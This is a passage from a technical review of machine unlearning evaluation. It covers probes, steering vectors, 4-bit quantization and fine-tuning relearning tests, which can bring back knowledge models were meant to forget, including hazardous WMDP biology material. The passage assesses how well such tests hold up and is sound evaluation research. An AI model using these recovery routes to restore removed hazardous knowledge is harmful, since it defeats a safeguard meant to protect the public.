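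The two inequalities also measure different things. The second holds the question fixed, so the output depends only on the model and on random sampling, and I(S; Z | C) is zero for every ordinary model, even one that always gives the right answer. This is because mutual information measures what the output adds for a reader who already knows which answers go with which questions. The first inequality does not hold the question fixed, so an internal state that only records which question someone asked gives the same reader information about the answer. A model that never learned the secret could therefore have a high value for the first quantity and zero for the second.

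Reisizadeh and colleagues don't measure ε in a real model either, so it's unclear whether a suitable direction exists. The geometry is a good reason to look inside a model, but only experiments can show whether unlearning hides knowledge this way.

### Why RMU passed a linear probe

The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which called its method CUT rather than RMU, reported a test with linear probes. At every layer, the researchers trained a probe on half of the questions to choose among the four options, then tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge.

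The later probes gave different results. RMU had the lowest, and so best, multiple-choice score of the three methods Reisizadeh and colleagues compared, at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But when the probes required written answers, the RMU model leaked more than the other two.

Unlearning can defeat a four-way probe by scrambling only the information that ranks the four options at one point in the text. A generative probe writes its answer word by word, so it can pick up information at each step, and the grader gives credit for partial answers.

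The generative probes are also much larger. Each is still a single linear layer, but it scores 32,000 words and word pieces instead of four options. Each of Zephyr's internal states has 4,096 numbers, so a generative probe has about 131 million weights, compared with about 16,000 for a four-way probe. A larger probe can extract more from the internal states, but it can also learn more from its own training examples.

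### Did the model know the answer, or did the probe?

The main objection to probing is that the probe may supply the answer itself. It could learn the answer during its own training, or it could learn to guess well from the question, which the internal states also encode.

Testing on held-out facts deals with the first problem, as long as the training examples don't give those facts away. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the data by question rather than by author, so about 16 of an author's 20 questions would be in the training set and four in the test set. An author's name, genre and books can come up in several answers, so a probe could learn them from one question and reuse them in another. Keeping all of an author's questions in the same set would prevent this. In the news test, only 20 of the 100 questions were held out, so one lucky answer can raise the score by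 five percentage points.

Testing a model on held-out facts doesn't rule out guessing. Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and newspapers around the world covered it before Llama 2 was trained. A model that had never seen the BBC article might work out the year of the stag party from that coverage. The probe's answer of 2005 is therefore weak evidence that the models remembered the article.

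The best control is to train the same probe on a model that never saw the forget set, such as the retrained reference model. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, did this with image classifiers that were meant to forget one class of pictures, such as aeroplanes. They trained a linear probe on labelled pictures of every class, including the forgotten one, and tested it on new pictures. These are its scores on the forgotten class in two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

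| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+, a form of gradient ascent | 67.1% | 67.2% |

The retrained models never predict the missing class on their own, but a probe can easily learn that class from labelled examples by using what the models learned from other pictures. On CIFAR-10, the model unlearned with random labels scores 15 points above the retrained one, which is good evidence that it kept something about the class. On CIFAR-100, it scores 79.0%, which is lower than the score for a model that never saw the class, so this high score does not show that unlearning failed.

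Gao and colleagues also propose methods that push the probe's score below that of the retrained model. These may help a developer who wants to make a subject hard to relearn, but a model can have forgotten its training data without the probe scoring that low.

The baseline also changes between experiments, so a tester can't reuse one experiment's baseline in another. On Tiny ImageNet, a third image collection in the same study, the probe scored only 46.4% on the retrained model.

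Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers without the class to be forgotten, using different random starting points, to see how much retrained models vary. They then compared the internal states of other models with those of the ten, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the forgotten pictures, another retrained model averaged 0.80, while a model unlearned with a method called SCRUB averaged only 0.52, although it never predicted the forgotten class. A low score shows that a model differs from retrained ones, but not why. Another unlearned model scored 0.02, and it was so badly damaged that it correctly classified only 28% of the pictures it was meant to remember.

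Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run their probes on a model that had never seen the forget set, although on TOFU this would have needed only a short fine-tuning run. Their results are good evidence that a model's output alone is a poor test of forgetting, but they don't establish how much the unlearned models remembered.

### Training a model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a countermeasure called PARS, short for Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression. During unlearning, probes learn to extract the forgotten text from four chosen layers, and the model's weights change to make those probes fail. PARS minimises:

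L_f + α·L_r − (β/n)·L_p

L_f is the usual loss for forgetting, L_r is the loss on the retain set, and L_p is the total loss of the best probes on the n chosen layers. L_p is subtracted, so training rewards the model for making the probes' predictions worse. The settings α and β weight the last two terms.

PARS did somewhat better than the other methods on most measures. On TOFU, the share of correct answers fell from 26.7% before unlearning to 13.0%, compared with 15.6% for SimNPO, the next best. With 64 samples per question, the leak rate fell from 84.3% to 73.7%, while NPO's was 75.9%. On the news questions, the leak rate fell from 96.4% to 80.6%, with SAM next at 83.3%. PARS added about two hours of training on each benchmark.

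The paper's introduction describes these results more favourably than its tables do. It reports perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in the 64-sample leak rate, but the table shows a reduction of about 13%.

When the researchers asked about the stag party, the layer-28 probe on the PARS model produced a phrase about Silicon Valley instead of a year. But PARS had trained the model against the same kind of probe at four layers, including layer 28. Patil and colleagues found that a defence designed for one way of reading the layers could fail against another. A fairer test of PARS would therefore use a different kind of probe on layers it did not target.

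### Reversing the effect of unlearning with a steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to or subtracted from a model's internal states while it answers, without changing its weights. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to test whether unlearning had removed facts about two of TOFU's authors. They started with versions of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 that had learned about all the authors, then trained them to say they didn't know the answers to questions about those two. In English, Qwen's score on these questions fell from 93% to about 3%.

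To build the vectors, the researchers made a copy of the model from before unlearning forget some other authors. They gave the copy and the model from before unlearning the same English questions about these authors and calculated the average difference between the two models' internal states at each layer. Averaging over many questions should cancel most of what is specific to any one author and leave the general effect of unlearning. They then subtracted this difference from the internal states of the model that had forgotten the original two authors.

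This recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also brought back some answers in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, even though the vectors came from English questions. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect. The vectors can't have supplied the facts about the two authors, because those facts weren't used to build them.

Some of the recovered answers may be guesses, because a model that stops saying "I don't know" will start guessing. Guesswork probably doesn't explain most of the effect, because when Qwen had learned the facts in only one language, it answered correctly in the others only 4% to 16% of the time. The researchers chose the strength of the steering by testing it on the forgotten questions, so they describe their results as an upper bound.

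This method is more useful to a developer than to an attacker. Building the vectors requires the model as it was before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. An attacker with only the unlearned model would need another way to find the right direction.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

Quantization rounds a model's weights, and people often use it to fit open-weight models on cheaper computers. Unlike probes and steering vectors, it adds nothing to the model, so if a quantized model gives an answer it had supposedly forgotten, the test is unlikely to have supplied that answer.

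Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a different group from the one that proposed NPO, found that rounding can undo unlearning. With N bits for each weight, a common method rounds every weight in a group to the nearest multiple of:

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

In their example the largest weight is 200, so the step Δ is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If unlearning changed one weight from 30 to 33, both values would round to 25 with 4 bits, and the change would disappear. With 8 bits they would round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change would remain.

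Unlearning usually changes weights only slightly, because developers want to preserve the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that popular unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas one Llama 3 model was trained with a peak rate of 0.0003. When weights are rounded to lower precision, many therefore take the same values as before unlearning.

They tested this on MUSE. The table gives scores out of 100 for reproducing passages from the Harry Potter books:

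| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions on the retain set close to the original's | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with the same restriction | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

The second and third unlearning results in the table change greatly when the models' weights are rounded. At full precision, NPO with the restriction scores slightly below the retrained reference, as a successfully unlearned model might. At 4 bits its score jumps to 70.9, while the reference model's stays about the same. Rounding does not make a model recite Harry Potter unless its weights already contain traces of the text.

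Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods that protect a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. These percentages seem to compare each model with the original at the same precision, without subtracting what a model can do without training on the forget set. By that calculation, the 4-bit reference model, which never trained on the news articles, "retains" about 54% of the original's ability to reproduce them. The 83% average therefore overestimates what the models remembered, but the Harry Potter results are hard to explain unless the models did remember some of what they were meant to forget.

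Lower precision obscures the letter widths that might reveal a name in a redacted document, but in a model it can obscure the changes that unlearning made.

SURE, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, makes larger changes but only to the parts of the model most closely linked to the forget set. With SURE, the model trained with restricted gradient ascent scored 16.4 on the Harry Potter passages at 4 bits, instead of 75.6. But its score on related material it was meant to remember fell to 35.5, compared with 51.3 without SURE.

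Later work suggests that developers can often prevent this failure but can't assume they have. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the problem again in Llama 2, and it was worst at 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026), which changes internal states during unlearning, reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit storage reduced the model's general usefulness. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can change slightly while the unlearning holds, so that rounding does less harm. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that unlearning was generally weaker with 4-bit storage than with 8-bit.

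*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that quantization is one of the easiest ways to attack an unlearned model, because it needs no special prompts or further training. Someone can also undo the unlearning by accident when they shrink a downloaded model to run it on a laptop. A developer who releases the weights can't control how other people store them, so tests of unlearning should include the 4-bit versions that users are likely to make.

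## Fine-tuning the model to see whether the knowledge returns

Unlike quantization, fine-tuning adds information to a model. In a relearning test, a tester briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model and then asks it about the material it was meant to forget. If the model answers correctly, the knowledge may have been in its weights all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught it. A badly designed relearning test is much like typing a missing name into a redacted PDF and then finding it there, which shows nothing about whether the redaction worked.

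*BLADE* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, fine-tunes unlearned models on the forget set itself and measures how much of the knowledge returns. Any working model would probably improve with that training, even one that had never seen the material.

Counting the training steps a model needs to recover a secret doesn't prove whether the secret had been removed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), models edited to suppress a memorised secret gave it a probability above 90% after one to three steps of training on it. The unedited model took two steps. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. That is probably right, because a probe could also read the secret from the edited model. But a model that had never seen the secret might also learn one short string in a few steps, and the paper's step counts don't include such a model.

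### Relearning speed

Models learn a fact faster when they already partly know it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured this in a model that had not undergone unlearning. Before fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 800 medical terms and their catalogue codes, they sampled 50 answers for each term. If at least one was correct, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that code. The model learned those codes in an average of 2.9 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the others in 11.4.

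The model also learned a code faster if the catalogue linked its term to many diseases, even after the researchers accounted for latent knowledge. A model may therefore relearn one subject faster than another because the first is better known, not because unlearning failed. The fair comparison is with how fast a model that never saw the forget set learns the same facts.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers took a model with some capability and trained it to behave like one that had never been exposed to it. The trained model still relearned the capability faster than the model it was imitating could learn it.

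Fast relearning is therefore evidence that the model retained the knowledge, if there is a reference model to compare it with. Slow relearning is poor evidence of removal, because some methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune, which would slow relearning even if all the knowledge were still there.

### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid much of this difficulty by testing the model on facts they didn't fine-tune it on. They choose independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They try to make a model forget them all, fine-tune it on a random selection, and test it on the others. If it gets those right, the fine-tuning can't have taught it the answers.

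Fine-tuning the model to answer some of the questions also recovers the answers to the others if unlearning has given it a general tendency to withhold that kind of fact. The fine-tuning weakens this tendency.

Their standard for removal is strict. If a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would have been if the right answer were 1949. In the notation of information theory, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the unlearned weights and Y is the correct answer. Nobody can measure this quantity directly for a large model, but high accuracy on the held-out facts shows that it is not zero.

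They tested an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU grouped into subjects with little overlap, and WMDP with most of its overlapping questions removed. For a fourth set, they invented people's birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning. Each test used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions.

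They tried RMU, GradDiff, and training on wrong answers, and limited the loss of accuracy on retained material to 5%. On all three sets of facts from the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back much of the model's knowledge about years.

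They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught a model the invented birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. The model's accuracy on those birth years rose from 35% after unlearning to 83% after the relearning test.

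In the ordinary test on invented birth years, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does, which would make them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks like TOFU could overstate how well unlearning works on real data. But this explanation can't hold in every case, because Yoon and colleagues recovered names that their model had also learned by fine-tuning.

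The test depends on the facts being independent, so it doesn't suit a capability such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent pieces. It could also miss knowledge if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the model, because fine-tuning on some facts would not expose the others.

There is separate evidence that fine-tuning a model on some isolated facts rarely teaches it others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi took 379 codes that their model had got wrong and left them out of the training data. Over 20 epochs of fine-tuning on other codes, the model began to give the right answer for only 5.8% of the 379, and did so more often for codes of which it had latent knowledge.

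### Calculating how much came back

The 88% recovery rate is one accuracy divided by another, not the share of lost knowledge that returned. Random guessing alone gets 25% of four-choice questions right. When Deeb and Roger gave the birth-year fine-tuning to a model that had never learned the birth years, its best score was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate just under 35% would mean that almost no knowledge had returned.

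A better measure subtracts what a never-exposed model can do:

recovered share = (U − N) / (O − N)

U, O and N are accuracies measured after the same fine-tuning, with U for the unlearned model, O for the original model, and N for a model that never saw the forget set.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model scores 80% both before and after the fine-tuning. Unlearning cuts the score to 27%, and fine-tuning raises it to 70%. By Deeb and Roger's measure, the recovery rate is 70/80, or 87.5%. If a never-exposed model reaches 30% after the same fine-tuning, the recovered share is:

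(70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 80%

But if the never-exposed model reaches 62%, the share is:

(70 − 62) / (80 − 62) = 44%

A model never exposed to the information might do this well if the fine-tuning data covered related material, or if it could rule out most of the wrong options from general knowledge. The formula omits the 27% because that figure measures how well unlearning suppressed the answers, not how much of the information remained in the weights.

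The second result is also much less certain. If each model answers 400 questions, sampling error alone means the 8-point gap between 70% and 62% could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14.5 points. The recovered share could then be anywhere from 8% to 81%, even if the 18-point gap in the denominator were exact. When the never-exposed model reaches only 30%, the same calculation gives about 67% to 93%.

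One model that never saw the information may not be enough for comparison, because retrained models vary. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) repeatedly retrained small models without some invented facts. For one fact in ten, the loss differed between retrainings by more than about 0.93, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability.

A developer who planned ahead could filter the material out of the training data from the start, which would produce a never-exposed model without retraining. *Position* (2026) recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute and stating what it is. One such substitute could be a model of similar size whose training data ends before the material was published. If no substitute exists, the tester can use the guessing rate for N, which gives an upper limit on the share, about 82% in the example.

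Deeb and Roger's results for facts from the original training have the same gap, because they had no comparison model that had never seen those facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that Deeb and Roger named this as an open problem. The paper provides the comparison by giving the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the facts, but only for knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as links between entities and are simpler than language models.

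### Loosely related data

An attacker may have none of the forgotten facts to train on, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether training on related text would bring them back. In one experiment, they used several methods to make a Llama 2 model forget a passage it had memorised from a Harry Potter novel. Then they fine-tuned it on general facts that GPT-4 had written about three of the main characters, which included no text from the passage.

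The researchers gave the model the first half of 15 extracts and scored how closely its continuation matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.84 before unlearning. Gradient ascent cut it to 0.19, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.78. With NPO, the average fell to 0.03 and rose to 0.72 after fine-tuning. Fifteen extracts is a small test, but fine-tuning on a list of facts about a character can't teach a model the exact wording of a novel.

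Their result on hazardous knowledge is harder to interpret. Another language model graded the Zephyr model's written answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average score was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 6.2 after fine-tuning on general background text that contained no direct answers. The final score is slightly above the original, so recovered knowledge may not fully explain the increase. The background text may have taught the model something useful, or made it more willing to answer.

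Hu and colleagues also built a simpler experiment to study how the knowledge returns. They trained a model to memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it forget the lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on parts of the lists that stopped at "Anthony". The result depended on how often the pair had appeared in the memorised data:

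| Fine-tuning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The percentages measure how often the model produced "Mark" again, although "Mark" never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Unlearning had made both names improbable but had left the association between them. Once fine-tuning made "Anthony" probable again, the model also produced "Mark" after it.

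Less closely related text brought the pair back much less often. Lists of women's names did so 20% of the time, and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" and gibberish each did so 9% of the time. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern with other unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included the forgotten examples was the strongest attack, and indirect substitutes recovered far less. Knowledge that doesn't return after fine-tuning on unrelated text may therefore still return when the text is better chosen.

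### Similar wording or the same subject

The subject of the fine-tuning text may matter less than it seems. In tests for an earlier benchmark called BLUR, data more relevant to the forgotten subject recovered more knowledge. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the datasets were different sizes. The model was trained for one pass through each, so larger datasets gave it more updates. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for each dataset and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

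Their TOFU experiment also separated the effect of a question's subject from that of its wording. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning the model on similarly worded questions about other authors soon brought back forgotten names. Fine-tuning it on questions about the forgotten authors themselves, covering details such as their birthplaces and occupations but not their names, brought back none.

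Yoon and colleagues measure how alike two sentences are by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "cat" and "cart" score 0.75. The questions about other authors' names scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the other questions about the forgotten authors scored 0.23.

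This explains the TOFU results better than the BLUR ones. For the Harry Potter questions, the filler text scored 0.18 and the most relevant text 0.19, but these scores are so low and close together that they mostly reflect how crude the measure is. Similar wording is also not always enough. Lists of women's names looked much like the lists that Hu and colleagues' model had memorised, but fine-tuning on them brought the pair back only a fifth of the time.

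The two studies may be describing the same mechanism. Nearly every answer in the TOFU test begins with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning raised the loss on this repeated phrasing more than on the names. Fine-tuning on other authors restored the phrasing, and the names came back too because the phrasing cued them, as "Anthony" cued "Mark".

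As a remedy, they have GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the method can't succeed mainly by suppressing one phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, none of the names returned during fine-tuning. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember, with an average score of 0.31 on the retained authors instead of 0.16. But the fine-tuning used only one style of question, and another style might still provide a cue that the rewording missed.

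### Fine-tuning only on retained data

It is hard to say exactly what a language model should have forgotten, so Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers small enough to retrain. They trained a network on the CIFAR-10 dataset, then used several methods to make it forget 500 of its 5,000 aeroplane pictures. Afterwards they fine-tuned it only on the retain set, which excludes those 500 pictures.

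Several of the methods had lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%, about the same as for a network retrained without them. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed near 50%. The retained pictures alone were not enough to teach a network to recognise the others, so the recovery depended on something left over from the original training.

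The experiment works only because the 500 pictures were unusual. A network can usually identify the aeroplane in an ordinary picture it has never seen. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose typical or random pictures instead, the retrained network already got nearly all of them right, so there was nothing to recover. Likewise, a fact that anyone could guess is useless for a relearning test on a language model.

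A common privacy test did not detect the remaining knowledge. It uses the network's loss on each picture to guess whether the picture was in the training data, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, one of the methods where fine-tuning restored almost all knowledge of the forgotten pictures, and 52.2% of the time for the retrained network.

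The effect was smaller on Imagenette, a collection of higher-resolution pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from 85.7% to 93.4% for SCRUB and fell from 67.5% to 63.5% for the retrained network. SCRUB had forgotten less in the first place, so there was less to recover.

Siddiqui and colleagues think the vulnerable methods leave the weights too close to their original values. They measured the distance by squaring the change in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The methods that moved the weights least tended to be the easiest to reverse.

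They therefore proposed moving the weights further from their original values. Their simplest method, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains the network on the retain set to repair the damage. After Weight Distortion on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on the retain set raised the network's accuracy on the forgotten pictures only from 45.8% to 58.6%. Another method, Weight Dist Reg, adds a reward during unlearning for moving the weights away from their original values.

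Both methods reduced general accuracy somewhat. On Imagenette, they scored 83% to 84% on new pictures, compared with 87.3% for the retrained network. Weight Dist Reg also failed on a network with about twice as many weights, which the researchers suspect was because they had reused their settings from the smaller one.

Distance may not be the right measure for language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* argues that the relationship between what a model forgets and what it retains is a better guide to whether the knowledge will return. Distance also can't prove removal, because a large change could alter everything else and leave the supposedly forgotten information intact.

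### Watching a forgotten rule come back

In a very small network, researchers can check the weights directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on sets of logical rules. A rule might require four particular inputs to be true, and the network had to answer yes if any rule was satisfied. The first layer's weights show which inputs belong to each rule, so the researchers could see whether a rule remained after unlearning.

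One experiment compared three ways of erasing a rule from a network. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network to know the rule better and then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. The third, distillation, trains a new network to imitate the old one using only data about the other rules.

The researchers then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs and counted the rule as recovered once the network recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of epochs for the networks that recovered:

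| Method | Trained on the erased rule | Trained on all rules | Trained on other rules only | Failed with other rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | none recovered | none recovered | 100% |

The distilled network had never trained on the erased rule, so it can serve as a rough reference for a model that never saw it. It took 17 epochs to learn the rule from direct examples, while the other networks took 7 or 10. When fine-tuned without examples of the rule, many of the other networks recovered it, but the distilled network never did.

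This is because gradient ascent and the task vector method left the weight pattern for the erased rule almost unchanged, while the distilled network's pattern had almost nothing in common with the original.

Kodama and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had brought the rule back by accident, since almost any small change might undo a shallow erasure. They measured how much of the change during fine-tuning lay along the same line as the change during unlearning, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The averages for the task vector method ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. For a rule with four inputs, a change in a random direction would average about 0.42. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have moved the model back along the line it had followed during unlearning.

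That fits what Siddiqui and colleagues found in much larger image networks. But nobody can yet read the rules in a language model this way, and its knowledge may not return in the same way.

### Higher scores without recovered knowledge

Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score on forgotten material by repairing damage to the model. In 2026 a researcher fine-tuned six versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on school mathematics problems. Each version had unlearned WMDP's biology material by a different method. The original model had scored 73.2% on the biology questions. The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its score on MMLU, the test of general academic subjects, fell by about three points. Mathematics problems don't teach biology, so most of this increase probably came from knowledge already in the weights.

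The GradDiff version also improved, from 26.4% to 54.1%. But its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9%, which is no better than guessing, to 54.7%. The unlearning had damaged the model's general abilities, and fine-tuning repaired them. Some of the biology it regained was presumably material it was supposed to forget, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

The researcher also read the models' explanations for their answers, mainly after a different intervention that removed one direction from the models' internal states without training them. Among the answers that changed from wrong to right, the researcher judged only 40% to be genuine for RMU and 47% for a variant of it. In the other cases, the explanation contradicted the answer, made no sense or didn't support it. A smaller check after fine-tuning found a similar pattern, though the researcher knew which model had written each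 response.

More than half of the apparently recovered answers came without a sound explanation, so they would have been little help to someone who needed to understand the subject. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of usable knowledge.

However, 100% is too high a standard for comparison. Even on questions that these models had answered correctly throughout, the researcher judged only 60% to 63% of the answers genuine, so much of the confusion came from the damage done by unlearning. The samples were also small.

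A model that scores 69.5%, far above chance, must have some information about the answers, even if it explains them badly. That information might come from the forgotten material or from general biology that the model was allowed to keep. Only giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the material could separate the two. The low share of genuine answers is a good reason to doubt that the models had regained a working understanding of the subject, but a weaker reason to doubt that information remained in their weights.

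Damage to a model can also make unlearning look stronger than it is. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), fine-tuning raised an RMU model's average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points, while models whose general abilities had collapsed recovered little. This was more because they could no longer answer the questions than because their unlearning had withstood fine-tuning.

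Fine-tuning is a poor test of whether forgotten knowledge will return when the model can answer very little, and *DurableUn* (2026) may contain such a case. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 200 general-purpose examples, the score on forgotten material rose from 0.028 to 0.436 for gradient ascent but fell from 0.040 to zero for the paper's own method. However, with what appear to be the same settings, the paper's method also scored only 0.045 on material the model was meant to retain.

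A tester should report general ability before and after fine-tuning, and check written answers as well as multiple-choice ones. Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU recovered easily on multiple-choice questions but not when it had to complete sentences.

### How much data and computing to use

How much fine-tuning a tester should do depends on the developer's claim. If the developer says that nobody will recover the information with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the tester should use all 1,000. If the developer says the information is gone, the claim sets no limit, so the tester should continue until further training stops helping to recover it.

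How long the tester can usefully fine-tune also depends on the data. If the data includes the forgotten examples, enough training will teach them to any model. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that, under such an attack, the knowledge returned with enough epochs for every method it tested. The useful result is then how much sooner the model recovers the knowledge than a never-exposed model learns it. Deeb and Roger's design allows much longer fine-tuning, because the facts are independent and more training on some doesn't teach the others.

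Published tests use little fine-tuning. *Beyond Forgetting* fine-tuned models on only five examples from a forget set, and reports that attacks which change the weights often restore nearly all of the original accuracy. Yoon and colleagues used 4 to 30 steps when they repeated the BLUR experiments. Deeb and Roger trained for six epochs at each of six learning rates, with two selections of held-out facts. That makes 12 runs for each model, or 36 if the test also includes the original model and one never exposed to the facts. Each run covers only 628 short questions, so the whole set takes very little compute compared with training a large model.

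Trying several settings matters more than one long run. Fine-tuning recovers nothing if the learning rate is too low and destroys the model if it is too high. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, three of five optimisers, the procedures that update the weights, recovered nothing useful. A tester who tried only one of those three would have reported that the unlearning had succeeded. The method that uses the most compute is also not always the most effective. Yoon and colleagues recovered more, and sooner, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, than by changing the whole model.

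Longer training can also make recovery harder to see. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, the success rate fell after about 40 steps. Yang and Yeung retrained models on forgotten facts and checked whether the models returned to their original condition, as they should if unlearning had done no lasting damage. Even the models that had never learned the facts met the fixed limit in only 7 of 45 cases, largely because the extra training had changed them in other ways.

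*When Forgotten Facts Return* notes that evaluations therefore report the worst result across all steps and learning rates. This is sensible, but the highest of many noisy scores will be too high even for a model that knows nothing. This bias may partly explain why Deeb and Roger's never-exposed model reached 31.2% when guessing would give 25%. The tester can allow for it by searching the same range of settings with the reference model, or by choosing the settings on one group of held-out facts and reporting the result on another.

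If an unlearning method suppresses less knowledge, the model has less to regain during the relearning test, which can skew comparisons between methods. To account for this, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves each model at many points during unlearning and compares versions that began the test with nearly the same accuracy.

If fine-tuning doesn't bring the knowledge back, the tester should run the same settings on a model known to contain hidden facts, such as the one Deeb and Roger built by training its two halves separately. If those facts don't return, the test was too weak to support any conclusion about the unlearned model. If they do, the test can find knowledge hidden in that way. A developer who wanted to defeat the test could still train a model to produce the facts only after a secret phrase, which no ordinary fine-tuning data would contain.

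## Removal methods that resist recovery, and what they still leave behind

Fine-tuning can't recover knowledge that a model never had. A developer's claim of removal is therefore strongest if the material never entered the training data, but the developer must then decide what to exclude before training begins.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data and filtered out text about the biology that WMDP tests for two others. They used a language model to list key terms from WMDP's 24,453 biology documents, then removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main dataset. For the last 50 billion tokens, they filtered the data for one of these two models less strictly, using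 a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restore about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens from the same WMDP documents, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' hazardous biology scores either. It did soon undo circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a trained model's internal states when it processes harmful text. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects in the filtered models.

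They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a score well above the 25% expected by chance needn't reflect any knowledge of biology. When the models had to judge each answer without the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

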